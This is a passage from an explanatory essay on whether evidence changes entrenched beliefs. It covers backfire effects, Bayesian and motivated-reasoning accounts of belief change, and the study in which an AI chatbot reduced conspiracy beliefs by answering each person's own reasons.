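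Some reports of backfire remain. Guess and Coppock cite a study in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary less willing to vaccinate, a result that Nyhan and Reifler later repeated. The corrections still reduced belief in the myth, so they backfired only on people's intention to vaccinate. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites other cases, including Republicans who became less supportive of climate policy after reading about the effects of climate change on health. Backfire probably happens sometimes, but nobody has shown how to produce it reliably.

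### Parallel updating and random assignment

Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) argues that people on both sides of a dispute move towards the evidence by similar amounts. The title refers to a graph with one line for each side. The lines start at different heights because the two sides disagree, but they are parallel because an argument changes both sides' average opinion by about the same amount.

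Coppock defends a weak form of the claim, that no group moves away from the argument. He admits that the strong form, that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false, since large experiments sometimes detect a difference between groups, such as three percentage points for Democrats and five for Republicans. He adds that these differences are usually too small to matter politically.

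Opinion polls can't test either form. Coppock gives two examples. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups of Americans that one polling organization tracked. On abortion, Democrats and Republicans held almost the same average views in the 1970s and 1980s and then moved far apart. The two parties could have responded alike to arguments about marriage and in opposite ways to arguments about abortion. But they may instead have heard different arguments about abortion. Or the parties may have moved apart because opponents of abortion became Republicans and supporters became Democrats, while few people changed their minds about abortion.

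Random assignment removes both problems. Researchers first ask people for their views or their party, then randomly choose who reads an argument. Within each party, readers and non-readers are then alike on average in everything else, including what they had already heard. Any later difference between them must come from the argument or from luck, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation with enough people. Lord, Ross and Lepper had no randomly assigned group of non-readers for comparison.

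Coppock used this method in new experiments, repeated some earlier ones and reanalysed others. An opinion piece, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moved people by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. He thinks we should expect effects of about this size, because if they were much larger, people would change their views with every advertisement.

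The claim covers only facts and arguments, not group cues, which are messages about who supports what. Group cues can easily push people in opposite directions. If Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican voters tend to like it more and Democratic voters tend to like it less.

Coppock also distinguishes being persuaded by an argument from liking the person who makes it. He imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border. She ends up furious with him, and opposes the wall even more because people like him support it. Yet his arguments slightly increase her support for other spending on border security. Martin's expression is therefore a poor guide to whether his friend has persuaded him.

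### Opinion articles and political advertisements

The longest-running of these experiments used real newspaper articles. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave about 3,570 Americans either one of five libertarian opinion articles or nothing to read. One article argued for a single rate of income tax. The researchers questioned everyone immediately and invited them back after 10 and 30 days.

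Reading an article moved people towards its conclusion by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Across the five articles, Republicans moved an average of 0.88 points and Democrats 0.58. In a similar experiment, about 2,170 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals moved in the same direction, but somewhat less. People hardly changed their views on topics that their article didn't discuss, so they were probably responding to its arguments.

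About half of the effect had disappeared after 10 days, but almost all of the rest remained at day 30. Coppock and colleagues had expected it to keep shrinking. They suggest that the article briefly made certain considerations more prominent in people's minds and also taught them something they retained.

A university summary of the work, *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), reports that 65% to 70% of readers agreed with the op-ed writers, against 50% of non-readers. The researchers had no direct question about agreement, so they set the cutoff for agreement at the middle of the non-readers' answers, which put the non-readers' figure at 50% by definition. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many people changed sides, and other cutoffs gave somewhat different effects. The shift on the seven-point scale is a better measure of the articles' effect.

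Coppock and colleagues also warn that their figures may be an upper limit, since people outside an experiment can skip an article they expect to dislike. They estimate that even a successful article reaches only about 0.2% of American adults. If it persuaded a tenth of its readers, national opinion would shift by 0.02 percentage points.

Political advertisements have small effects on those who see them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed viewers' ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their voting intentions by less than one percentage point.

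The researchers found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the small average does not seem to come from advertisements winning over one party's voters and repelling the other's. The effects were also small whether the advertisement attacked a candidate or promoted one, and whether it ran early or late. By 2016 most Americans had heard a great deal about the main candidates, so another 30-second advertisement probably told them little. Fewer had probably read a thousand words on the tax system, so reading that much could tell them more.

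### Why the two sides can stay far apart

Five political scientists discussed Coppock's book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). They largely accepted that backfire, where evidence pushes people away from the view it supports, is rare. Diana Mutz asked how the two sides could ever agree if they always move in the same direction. Jamie Druckman answered that the original gap between them mostly remains.

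Two sides that move in parallel can still converge, depending on whether arguments shift their percentages or their odds equally. If every argument added five percentage points to both sides' support for a policy, they would remain equally far apart until one of them reached 100%. But if every argument multiplied the odds they give a claim by the same amount, as Bayes' rule requires when people agree on how strong the argument is, enough arguments in one direction would bring them together.

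Seth Hill tested something close to the second case in *Learning Together Slowly* (2017). Participants gave their confidence in statements of political fact, then received a series of signals about whether each statement was true. The signals were sometimes wrong, but participants knew how reliable they were, so Hill could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person's confidence should move. On average, it moved about 73% of that distance. People responded about correctly to signals that agreed with their existing beliefs and too little to signals that didn't. Even so, the two sides' beliefs moved closer together and towards the truth.

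Suppose each signal is right three times in four, so its likelihood ratio should be 3. People who move only 73% as far as they should on the logarithmic scale treat the ratio as about 2.2. Now suppose a sceptic who starts at 10% and a believer who starts at 90% both receive a run of signals that the statement is true.

| Signals received | Sceptic | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
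| 2 | 36% | 98% | 62 points |
| 4 | 73% | 99.6% | 26 points |
| 8 | 98.5% | almost 100% | 1 point |

If the sceptic gave these unwelcome signals less weight than the believer did, she would need more of them to reach the same conclusion, but she would still reach it. Hill's participants had a supply of fresh signals whose reliability nobody disputed, which Martin and his friend lack. They also received a small payment for accuracy, and they were judging facts. Druckman doubts that information could bring people together on policies, where they also want different things.

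The critics worried more about what people see outside experiments. Andrew Little pointed out that if the two sides receive different information, their views will move apart even if both would respond identically to the same article. John Sides and Eunji Kim added that most real political messages come with group cues, which Coppock sets aside, and that experimenters make people read things they might never choose to read. So a country can become more polarized even if people update in parallel.

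Sides also asked whether the parties still move in parallel if one moves two or three times as far as the other. Among the general public, Republicans moved 1.13 points on the flat tax and Democrats moved 0.54. Coppock calls these effects similar because both are positive and neither is huge, but a reader could fairly call them different. There is no neutral way to settle this in general. For example, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 percentage points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans between 2001 and 2017. Relative to its starting level, however, it rose by 70% among Democrats and 90% among Republicans, so either party could be said to have changed more.

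People can move towards evidence and still be protecting their beliefs. Little thinks that wanting to keep a belief will more often weaken the effect of evidence than reverse it, and may be why the two sides don't converge. The experiments have largely refuted the boldest prediction about motivated reasoning, that people move away from unwelcome evidence, but Kunda's milder version of the theory predicts most of what they found.

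### The people an average can hide

Suppose nine people in ten move five points towards the evidence, while the tenth moves 15 points away. The average still moves three points towards it, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would miss the backfire. She can't identify the tenth person either, because she can't observe what the same person would believe both with and without reading the article. Guess and Coppock therefore concede that they could have proved that backfire occurred but can't prove that it never does.

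Guess and Coppock looked for indirect signs that some people move away from the evidence. If some people move towards it and others away, the answers of those who saw it should be more spread out than everyone else's. In the gun control experiment they weren't. In the minimum wage experiment, one pair of videos did spread opinions out, but this could also happen if everyone moved towards the evidence and some moved further than others. Guess and Coppock also split people by party, by ideology, and by how extreme their views were and how much they cared about the issue, and found that no group moved away from the evidence.

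They then used a statistical model to estimate the effect on each person, and reported that 93% of people had a positive estimated response to positive information. A later correction to the article, *Errata*, reports that the figure varies each time the model runs, and that ten new runs gave between 97.7% and 99.6%. These figures could still miss people whose opinions moved against the information, because the model's estimates are based only on what the survey recorded about each person. If one of those people has the same age, party and earlier opinion as someone who didn't react that way, the model will give both the same estimate.

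Counting everyone whose answer moved the wrong way after a correction would exaggerate backfire, because people give slightly different answers when asked twice. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability*, compared people who read corrections with people who answered the same questions again without reading them. Backfire was no more common among those who read corrections, on any of the 21 false claims tested. Apparent backfire was most common on the claims that people answered least consistently, and was unrelated to how important they thought the issue was. Much of the apparent defiance in individual answers may therefore be random variation.

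### Whether people hold firm and then give way

People might also respond differently to a little bad news than to a lot. *The Affective Tipping Point* (Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson, 2010) describes a simulated presidential primary in which participants read about invented candidates on a computer. The researchers varied how much of the information about each participant's favourite candidate was unwelcome. Participants who read a little bad news seemed to like their candidate more than those who read none. With larger amounts, their support weakened and eventually fell below where it would have been without the bad news.

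The researchers think that people at first defend a candidate they like, but that growing anxiety eventually makes them pay attention to the evidence. If they are right, an argument that seems to backfire may only have been too short, and Martin's friend should keep arguing. Their account would also reconcile the rare reports of backfire with the many experiments that found none.

The evidence that large doses of bad news move people in the expected direction is much stronger than the evidence that small doses move them the wrong way. Guess and Coppock point out that the large doses had clear effects, while the effects of the small doses were too small to distinguish from zero. The results are therefore also consistent with people barely responding to a little bad news and responding as expected to a lot, without ever moving the wrong way.

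The tipping point is still only a possibility, supported by one experiment that nobody seems to have directly replicated. Guess and Coppock varied the dose in their death penalty experiment, giving some people one unwelcome study to read and others two, but they summarized the results with a straight line, which could miss a small rise before a fall. A better test would need several doses and enough people at the lowest one to detect a small effect.

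### What reviews of corrections find

*Fact-Checking*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 30 studies by Walter, Cohen and colleagues, found that fact-checks made political beliefs more accurate by about 0.3 of a standard deviation on average. People's existing beliefs and ideology weakened the effect. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to counter health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire.

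It is less certain that corrections work on false claims about science. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) combined 205 results from more than 60,000 people. The average effect was about 0.2 of a standard deviation, but the margin of error included zero. Corrections worked better when they were detailed, when people already knew both sides of the issue, and when the issue didn't divide people politically. The last finding fits the worry about deeply held beliefs, but it suggests that corrections on divisive issues have less effect, not that they backfire.

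Even when a correction works, people usually go on relying on the false claim to some extent. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes considerable evidence for it. The effect occurs even with invented news stories in which nobody has a stake, so, as with Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's observers, it needn't mean that anyone is protecting a belief.

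Some researchers feared that corrections might also backfire because they have to mention the false claim, which makes it more familiar, and familiar claims seem truer. In their 2026 review, Lee and Albarracín explain that people may store "vaccines are dangerous" with a mental label marking it false, and later remember the claim without the label. They conclude that backfire is uncommon but still a risk when someone repeats a falsehood without clearly saying it is false. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an experiment that tracked readers' eye movements, an explicit reminder of the original claim made the correction work better. Martin's friend can mention the claim he wants to correct, provided he says plainly what is wrong with it.

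A more important side effect may be distrust of true information. *From emergence to amplification* also describes research in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people more suspicious of both true and false information. Researchers who measured only belief in the false claim would count this as a success.

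## Is resistance caused by motives or by prior beliefs?

Martin reads a study that finds no deterrent effect, says its methods are poor, and becomes only slightly less sure that deterrence works. He may have criticised the methods because he disliked the conclusion, or because the conclusion conflicts with many other things he believes, just as anyone would suspect a thermometer that read 60°C in a London garden. Both explanations predict that unwelcome evidence will change people's beliefs less than an outsider would expect, so most backfire experiments can't distinguish between them.

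### Two men who give the same answers

Suppose Martin is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and doesn't mind whether it does. He thinks half of all studies on the question are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. If he follows Bayes' rule, this is how he will respond to a single study:

| What the study finds | How likely he thinks it is to be sound | His confidence in deterrence afterwards |
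|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters | 62% | 95% |
| It doesn't deter | 26% | 79% |

Even if the two studies used identical methods, he would think the one he agrees with is more than twice as likely to be sound. Given what he believes, he is right to, because he expects a sound study to find deterrence 82% of the time and a flawed one only 50% of the time. A finding of deterrence is therefore evidence that a study is sound. His friend, who thinks there is only a 10% chance of deterrence, would rate the two studies the other way round. Their ratings would show the same bias that Lord, Ross and Lepper found, even though neither of them wants a particular answer to be true.

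Suppose another man, Colin, has evidence that leaves open whether the death penalty deters murder. He ought to be 50% sure that it does, and to think each study 50% likely to be sound. But he would like it to deter murder, so he rates the study that found deterrence 62% likely to be sound and the other 26%, as Martin did. An experimenter who collects only these ratings can't tell the two men apart.

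She could first ask each man how sure he is that deterrence works. If Colin says 50%, his ratings of the studies will reveal his motive. But if wishful thinking has already raised his confidence to 90%, he can reason correctly from that belief when he judges both studies, and all his answers will match Martin's.

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence on why people reject climate science fits two explanations equally well. These people may be protecting their political views, as many researchers had assumed, or they may want the right answer but disagree with others about whom and what to trust.

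### What else changes when the conclusion changes

The problem affects the two most common experiments on political bias. In one, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary whether the result suits the participant's party. In the other, they give everyone the same information but vary which party endorses it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that both designs often change other things along with participants' motives, so a difference between the groups isn't necessarily caused by those motives.

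They give an example in a companion paper. Dan Kahan had Americans take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that measures how readily people think analytically, and described it as a test of open-minded thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right did the reverse. This gap between left and right was widest among the people who scored best on the test. But someone who is already confident that the climate is changing has a reason, apart from any political motive, to doubt a test on which sceptics score as more reflective. The same objection applies to Kahan's numeracy experiment, which swapped the results in a table about gun control.

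The companion paper, *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), also points out that the heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's caffeine research became substantially more worried about the disease, however harshly they rated the study. Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs instead of ratings, using a version of Seth Hill's method. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans said how likely they thought 16 political statements were to be true, half favouring each party. After each answer, they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing it would be right two times in three. Someone who gave a statement a 30% chance and then saw TRUE should raise that to 46%, whichever party the statement favours. Since the calculation starts from each person's prior, the researchers wouldn't mistake a difference in priors for bias.

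The researchers found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and consistent evidence that their final beliefs were closer to what Bayes' rule required. This counts against the idea that clever people are especially good at protecting their beliefs, but it isn't a very hard test, because a one-word signal gives a clever person no argument to criticize.

### A message that carries no information

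In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler found a way to rule out prior beliefs as an explanation. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. Each person gave the figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

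Participants then read a message saying either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. A computer randomly picked the message's source, which was either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News.

Suppose a Democrat guesses 50 and reads that the answer is greater. True News would send that message if the rate were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the rate were below 50. She gave each possibility a 50% chance, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her belief about which source sent it. The same holds for a Republican who guesses 60 and reads a message comparing the answer with 60, because each person's guess already reflects what they believed about crime.

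People nevertheless thought that messages suiting their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. People trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than welcome political messages and more than unwelcome ones.

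On average, people thought a political message 57% likely to be true, so the gap is roughly between 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. The same gap would appear if a welcome message came with a small piece of extra evidence in its favour, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and an unwelcome message came with equally strong evidence against it. In Thaler's model, a wish likewise acts as an extra signal that a person adds to the real one.

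Even a small effect could add up over several arguments. The five arguments that should move Martin from 5% to 62.7% against deterrence would move him to only about 40% if he discounted each one by a factor of 1.2. Nobody knows whether wanting to keep a belief actually makes people discount every argument against it in this way.

Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political questions, by 6 points, but not on neutral ones. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they would have liked, so accurate messages were often unwelcome. This suggests that some prior beliefs come from earlier wishful thinking. If so, showing that someone resists evidence because of a prior belief doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

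People may type a hasty guess, think again when the message appears, and decide that the truth is probably more favourable to their party than they had said. This innocent explanation is hard to exclude. Thaler points out that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but everyone could improve on a hasty guess in that time. Still, it would be odd for honest second thoughts to favour people's own party on so many subjects.

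### Payment for accuracy and news about oneself

People can also give survey answers that favor their side without believing them, and researchers have tried to discourage this with money. In 2015 John Bullock and three colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, greatly narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later found that much of the gap remained when people were paid.

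Neither result separates motives from priors. If a gap closes when money is at stake, people were probably answering to support their side rather than saying what they believed. If it stays open, they probably mean what they say, but they may believe it because they want to or because of what they have read.

Payment is more informative in a design like Thaler's, where prior beliefs shouldn't matter. Each answer affected a participant's chance of winning a $10 bonus, and the 9-point gap appeared anyway. Half of the participants also made a second guess after the message, and they were more likely to follow the message if it suited their party. Some people might have given up a little money to make a political point, but someone who only wanted to do that would have done it in the first guess and had no reason to go further in the second.

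Economists have also looked for motivated reasoning in how people respond to good and bad news. They usually give people a test, ask them how likely they are to have scored in the top half, and then give them a signal about whether they did that is right more often than not. Someone who wants to think well of herself should respond more to a good signal than to an equally reliable bad one. Thaler lists eight studies of good and bad news, some about money instead of ability. Three found a stronger response to good news and five didn't. Other experiments have found a stronger response to bad news.

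Thaler thinks these designs make a small bias hard to detect. People respond too little to informative signals of every kind, and it takes a lot of data to pick out a small bias from that much larger error. In *The Fake News Effect*, which avoids this problem, people did put more trust in messages saying they had done better than they thought. But when Thaler later looked at men and women separately, only the men showed the bias.

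### Room to choose an explanation

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) controlled for prior beliefs by giving people a stake in something they knew nothing about. In a laboratory at Purdue University, 193 students looked at two carts on a screen, each holding one urn labelled X and one labelled Y. A computer chose X or Y using odds shown on the screen, chose a cart by tossing a coin, and drew a ball from the chosen urn in that cart. The students saw only the ball's colour, and then said how likely it was that the computer had chosen X.

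In one block of 27 rounds, students earned the same whichever letter the computer chose. In the other, they earned about 13 cents more if it chose X. The extra money gave them a reason to hope for X but no reason to expect it. In each round, accurate answers also gave them the best chance of winning a prize of about 53 cents, so wishful thinking cost them money.

In one of the nine problems, the computer was equally likely to choose X or Y, and the urns held these balls:

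| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cart B | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Suppose the ball is purple. If it came from cart A, there is a 74% chance that the urn was X, but if it came from cart B, the chance is 29%. Cart B is the slightly better explanation because it holds more purple balls. A student who follows Bayes' rule weighs both possibilities and puts the chance of urn X at 49%, while one who accepts the better explanation and ignores the other puts it at 29%.

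Qiao's model, like Thaler's, treats a wish for X as extra evidence for X. This also makes cart A seem to fit better, because a purple ball from cart A would be good news. The table shows the model's predictions for the two kinds of student as the wish gets stronger.

| Strength of the wish, as a likelihood ratio | Answer from weighing both carts | Answer from the best-fitting cart |
|---|---|---|
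| 1 (no wish) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.2 | 53% | 33% |
| 1.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.8 | 63% | 83% |

As the wish gets stronger, the answer of a student who weighs both carts rises gradually. The answer of a student who picks a single cart also rises gradually until the wish reaches about 1.7, when cart A starts to look like the better explanation and the answer more than doubles. This student hasn't denied anything about the ball or the urns, and has only changed which cart the ball seems to have come from. Everyday evidence usually allows several explanations, so a wish can have a large effect by moving someone from one explanation to another. Martin does something similar if he credits a fall in murders to the death penalty and blames a rise on a shortage of police.

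Qiao sorted the students by their answers in the rounds where they had no stake. The 132 who answered roughly as Bayes' rule requires raised their answers by only 0.5 percentage points when X paid more, which could easily be chance. The 33 who tended to adopt the best-fitting cart raised theirs by 8.4 points. In the problem above, seven students had given answers close to the best-fit ones. When X paid more, six of those answers jumped, mostly to about what the other cart implied.

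These results tentatively suggest that a wish has more effect on people who settle on one explanation. But with looser assumptions about how many mistakes each kind of student makes, 63 students count as best-fit and the two effects shrink to 4.9 and 0.1 points. The model also predicts that the wish should have more effect when the two carts fit almost equally well, which the data didn't clearly show.

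The model doesn't easily explain the size of the difference either. In the example, a wish that raised the careful students' answers by half a point would have a strength of about 1.02, far too weak to make anyone switch carts. So the best-fit students probably reasoned differently and also either cared more about the 13 cents or resisted the temptation less.

Some of the 8.4 points may also be a side effect of the sorting. In seven of the nine problems, the best-fit answer gives X a lower probability than the Bayesian answer does. People sorted into the best-fit group partly by chance would therefore tend to give higher answers in the other block, even if their wishes had no effect. But most of the group fitted the pattern too well for this to explain all 8.4 points.

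Other experiments conflict on whether uncertainty increases wishful thinking. Qiao cites one that found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous, and another that found a bias towards good news only when people knew how accurate the feedback was. In a third, people who saw two identical flattering reports were more likely to treat them as independent evidence than people who saw two identical unflattering ones. This meant counting the same favourable evidence twice, but participants' final beliefs about their own test scores showed no clear bias.

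### Whether it matters what people learn first

A person who follows Bayes' rule should end up with the same belief whatever order she learns things in. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this to test for motives with realistic political information. People can pay less attention to reasons that would embarrass their party only once they know where it stands. If they do this, learning the party's position first should affect their beliefs more than learning it last.

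The researchers recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot proposals, such as Colorado's 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully present it as backed by Democrats or as backed by Republicans. Participants also read a short reason for or against each proposal. The researchers chose at random which endorsement and which reason each person saw, and in what order.

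When people's own party endorsed a policy, their voting intentions changed more than twice as much as when they were given a reason in favour of it. People also found reasons more persuasive when they already agreed with them. These results may not be signs of bias, though many researchers would have read them that way. The endorsement had no more effect when people saw it first, so there was no sign that it distorted how they took in the reasons. They may simply have regarded their party's support as good evidence that they would like the policy.

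*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* supports the view that people rely on their party mainly because they know little about the policy. In two large experiments, information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, while getting people to think harder did not do so by itself.

In their second study, Little and Nunnari left parties out and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. People who had to argue for the proposal were more likely to say they would vote for it than people who had to argue against it, by about 7% among those who learned their side after reading and nearly 12% among those who learned it before. Everyone read the same kind of material, so knowing what they would have to defend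 seems to have changed how they read it.

The ballot proposals were mostly unfamiliar, and few participants can have had much of their identity invested in them. Thaler asked about crime, guns and racial discrimination, which may be why party loyalty had an effect there but not here. The order test also can't detect every kind of motivated reasoning. Andrew Little has argued elsewhere that a person whose wish affects only their prior will respond to later evidence as an honest person with the same prior would. Colin does this once his wish has brought him to 90%, so almost no experiment could detect his motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari think this kind does less harm in the long run, since enough evidence would make the beliefs of people with different wishes converge.

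### What a persuader can do about it

Martin's friend needn't settle the scientific question, but he should try to work out what is holding Martin back, because the remedies differ.

If Martin distrusts the researchers, his friend should look for a source Martin trusts. In the example at the start, Martin thought the study had an even chance of being sound, and its finding of no deterrence lowered his confidence in deterrence from 90% to 79%. If he had trusted the researchers enough to be 90% sure beforehand that the study was sound, the same finding would have lowered his confidence to 59%.

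If Martin trusts the researchers but knows a lot that points the other way, he needs more evidence. Two independent studies of the ordinary kind would bring him to 62%, and a third study would bring him to 41%.

If Martin would lose something by accepting the conclusion, it may help to reduce that loss. He also believes that murderers deserve to die, so his friend could point out that he can stop believing the death penalty deters murder and still support it. The friend should also avoid making him defend a side before he has heard the evidence, given what happened to the people Little and Nunnari assigned to argue. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, which reports experiments on Obama's health care law, suggests a similar approach.

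Weak arguments may backfire when someone wants to keep a belief. If Martin divides the likelihood ratio of every unwelcome argument by 1.2, an argument with a ratio of 1.1 will leave him slightly more confident in deterrence than he was before. His friend would then do better to leave out the weakest ones.

Martin's friend can learn something by first showing him a study by researchers he admires. If it moves him no further than a study by strangers, distrust of the source probably wasn't the obstacle. But if Martin stops admiring the researchers as soon as he reads their result, his friend still can't tell whether a motive is behind his resistance, because a man with no wish for either answer might do the same.

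## Can tailored argument change entrenched beliefs?

Martin's friend may have been arguing against reasons that Martin doesn't hold. If Martin believes in deterrence mainly because his uncle, a prison guard, says that inmates fear execution, then a neighbouring state's murder rate hardly affects his belief. Most persuasion experiments have the same weakness, because they give everyone the same article, video or correction.

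Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether tailored arguments work better than general ones. Psychologists often treat belief in them as the standard example of resistance to evidence, and explain it by the needs it satisfies, such as the need for certainty or to feel unique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected a simpler explanation, which is that a general rebuttal may never address the evidence that convinced a particular person. Believers often know a lot about their theory, much of it wrong, and different believers rely on different evidence.

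### Answering each believer's own reasons

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded those who answered below 50. In the treatment group, the model received each person's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue them out of the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

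| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in belief after arguing with the AI | 21% | 19% |
| Average fall after the unrelated chat | 1% | 3% |
| Difference between the groups, in points | 16.8 | 12.3 |

The difference was just as large two months later. Even if the 14% of people who missed the follow-up had all gone back to their old beliefs, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. The opinion pieces and advertisements Coppock studied typically moved people by about five points.

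The average change was modest in terms of Bayes' rule. Someone whose confidence falls by one-fifth, from 80% to 64%, has treated the conversation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 against the theory. Martin gave his friend's remark almost as much weight when he went from 95% to 90%. But the average combines people who barely moved with people who gave up their theory. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

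Whether these beliefs were entrenched depends on whether the word means held with confidence or important to a person's worldview. Many participants were extremely confident, and their belief still weakened. The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was important to their understanding of the world. Even among those who gave it the highest importance, belief still fell by about 6 points, though the margin of error ran from almost nothing to 11. In a second analysis of the same group, the typical fall was nearer 10 points.

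Few of these conspiracy beliefs can have been important to anyone's social life. The most common topic was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and a person can change her mind about that without losing friends. Costello and his colleagues also note that they didn't test people who attend conspiracy groups or events.

Two further results suggest that people were responding to evidence. In the first study, participants also became less confident in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. And about 1% of participants, only about 25 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall, although the model had the same instructions to argue against it, but the estimate is very imprecise with so few people. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true.

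### Errors in the published data

In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had told the journal about two problems. They hadn't applied the rules for excluding participants as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and approximate size, and *Science* was checking this.

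That September they released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not seem to have published a correction to the article. The detailed figures above come from the original version, so some may change slightly.

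New experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. Brendan Nyhan, whose early work started the search for backfire effects, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Chance, politeness and real change

People's ratings can fall even if they haven't changed their minds. Anyone's answer to a 100-point question varies a little from day to day, so a group selected for high answers will usually give lower ones the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose people's answers average 75, and half of the variation between them is random. Those who answer 95 today will average 85 if you ask again, even if nobody has argued with them.

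The control group accounts for this problem. Its members were selected in the same way, and their belief fell by only 1% to 3%.

Participants may still have reported weaker belief out of politeness. Someone who has just spent eight minutes hearing why her theory is wrong knows which answer is expected, while someone who has been talking about dogs doesn't. The two-month follow-up makes politeness less likely, since few people would keep it up for that long. The best evidence against it comes from *Just the facts* (2025), a later experiment by the same three researchers, in which 1,297 people talked to one of eight versions of the chatbot. One version tried to persuade people without offering any counter-evidence. Those participants presumably knew which answer was expected as well as the others did, yet the chatbot had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

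The researchers also put their chatbot on a public website, where results are harder to interpret than in a controlled experiment. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that about 61% of visitors became less certain of their theory, 23% stayed the same and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern, seen in 9% of visitors, was to answer 100% both before and after talking to the chatbot. True 100% certainty can't change, but as Dollman says, people who give that answer may not mean it literally, or may be joking.

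There was no control group, so the 17% may not all have hardened their beliefs in response to the argument. Swire-Thompson's work on corrections shows that much apparent backfire comes from people answering inconsistently. The same caution applies to the 61%. The visitors were also mostly well-educated Democrats who had chosen to test themselves against a chatbot called DebunkBot.

### Which part of the conversation worked

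The chatbot was friendly and patient, and it supplied facts, explanations and advice on how to think. *Just the facts* tried to separate some of these features. The chatbot still reduced belief when the researchers announced that it was trying to change people's minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. The researchers found no reduction only when the chatbot had to argue without counter-evidence. Each version had only about 160 participants, so they could have missed a small effect in that case, but probably not one of the usual size.

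Friendliness seems to matter less than one might expect. David Rand, one of the three researchers, told Nieman Lab that the chatbot worked just as well when they instructed it to skip building rapport and only present the facts. In an interview carried by To Vima, he said that when participants believed they were talking to an expert, a condescending one persuaded them as well as a polite one. But condescension made people less willing to talk, which matters a great deal to someone like Martin's friend, who can't pay Martin to keep talking.

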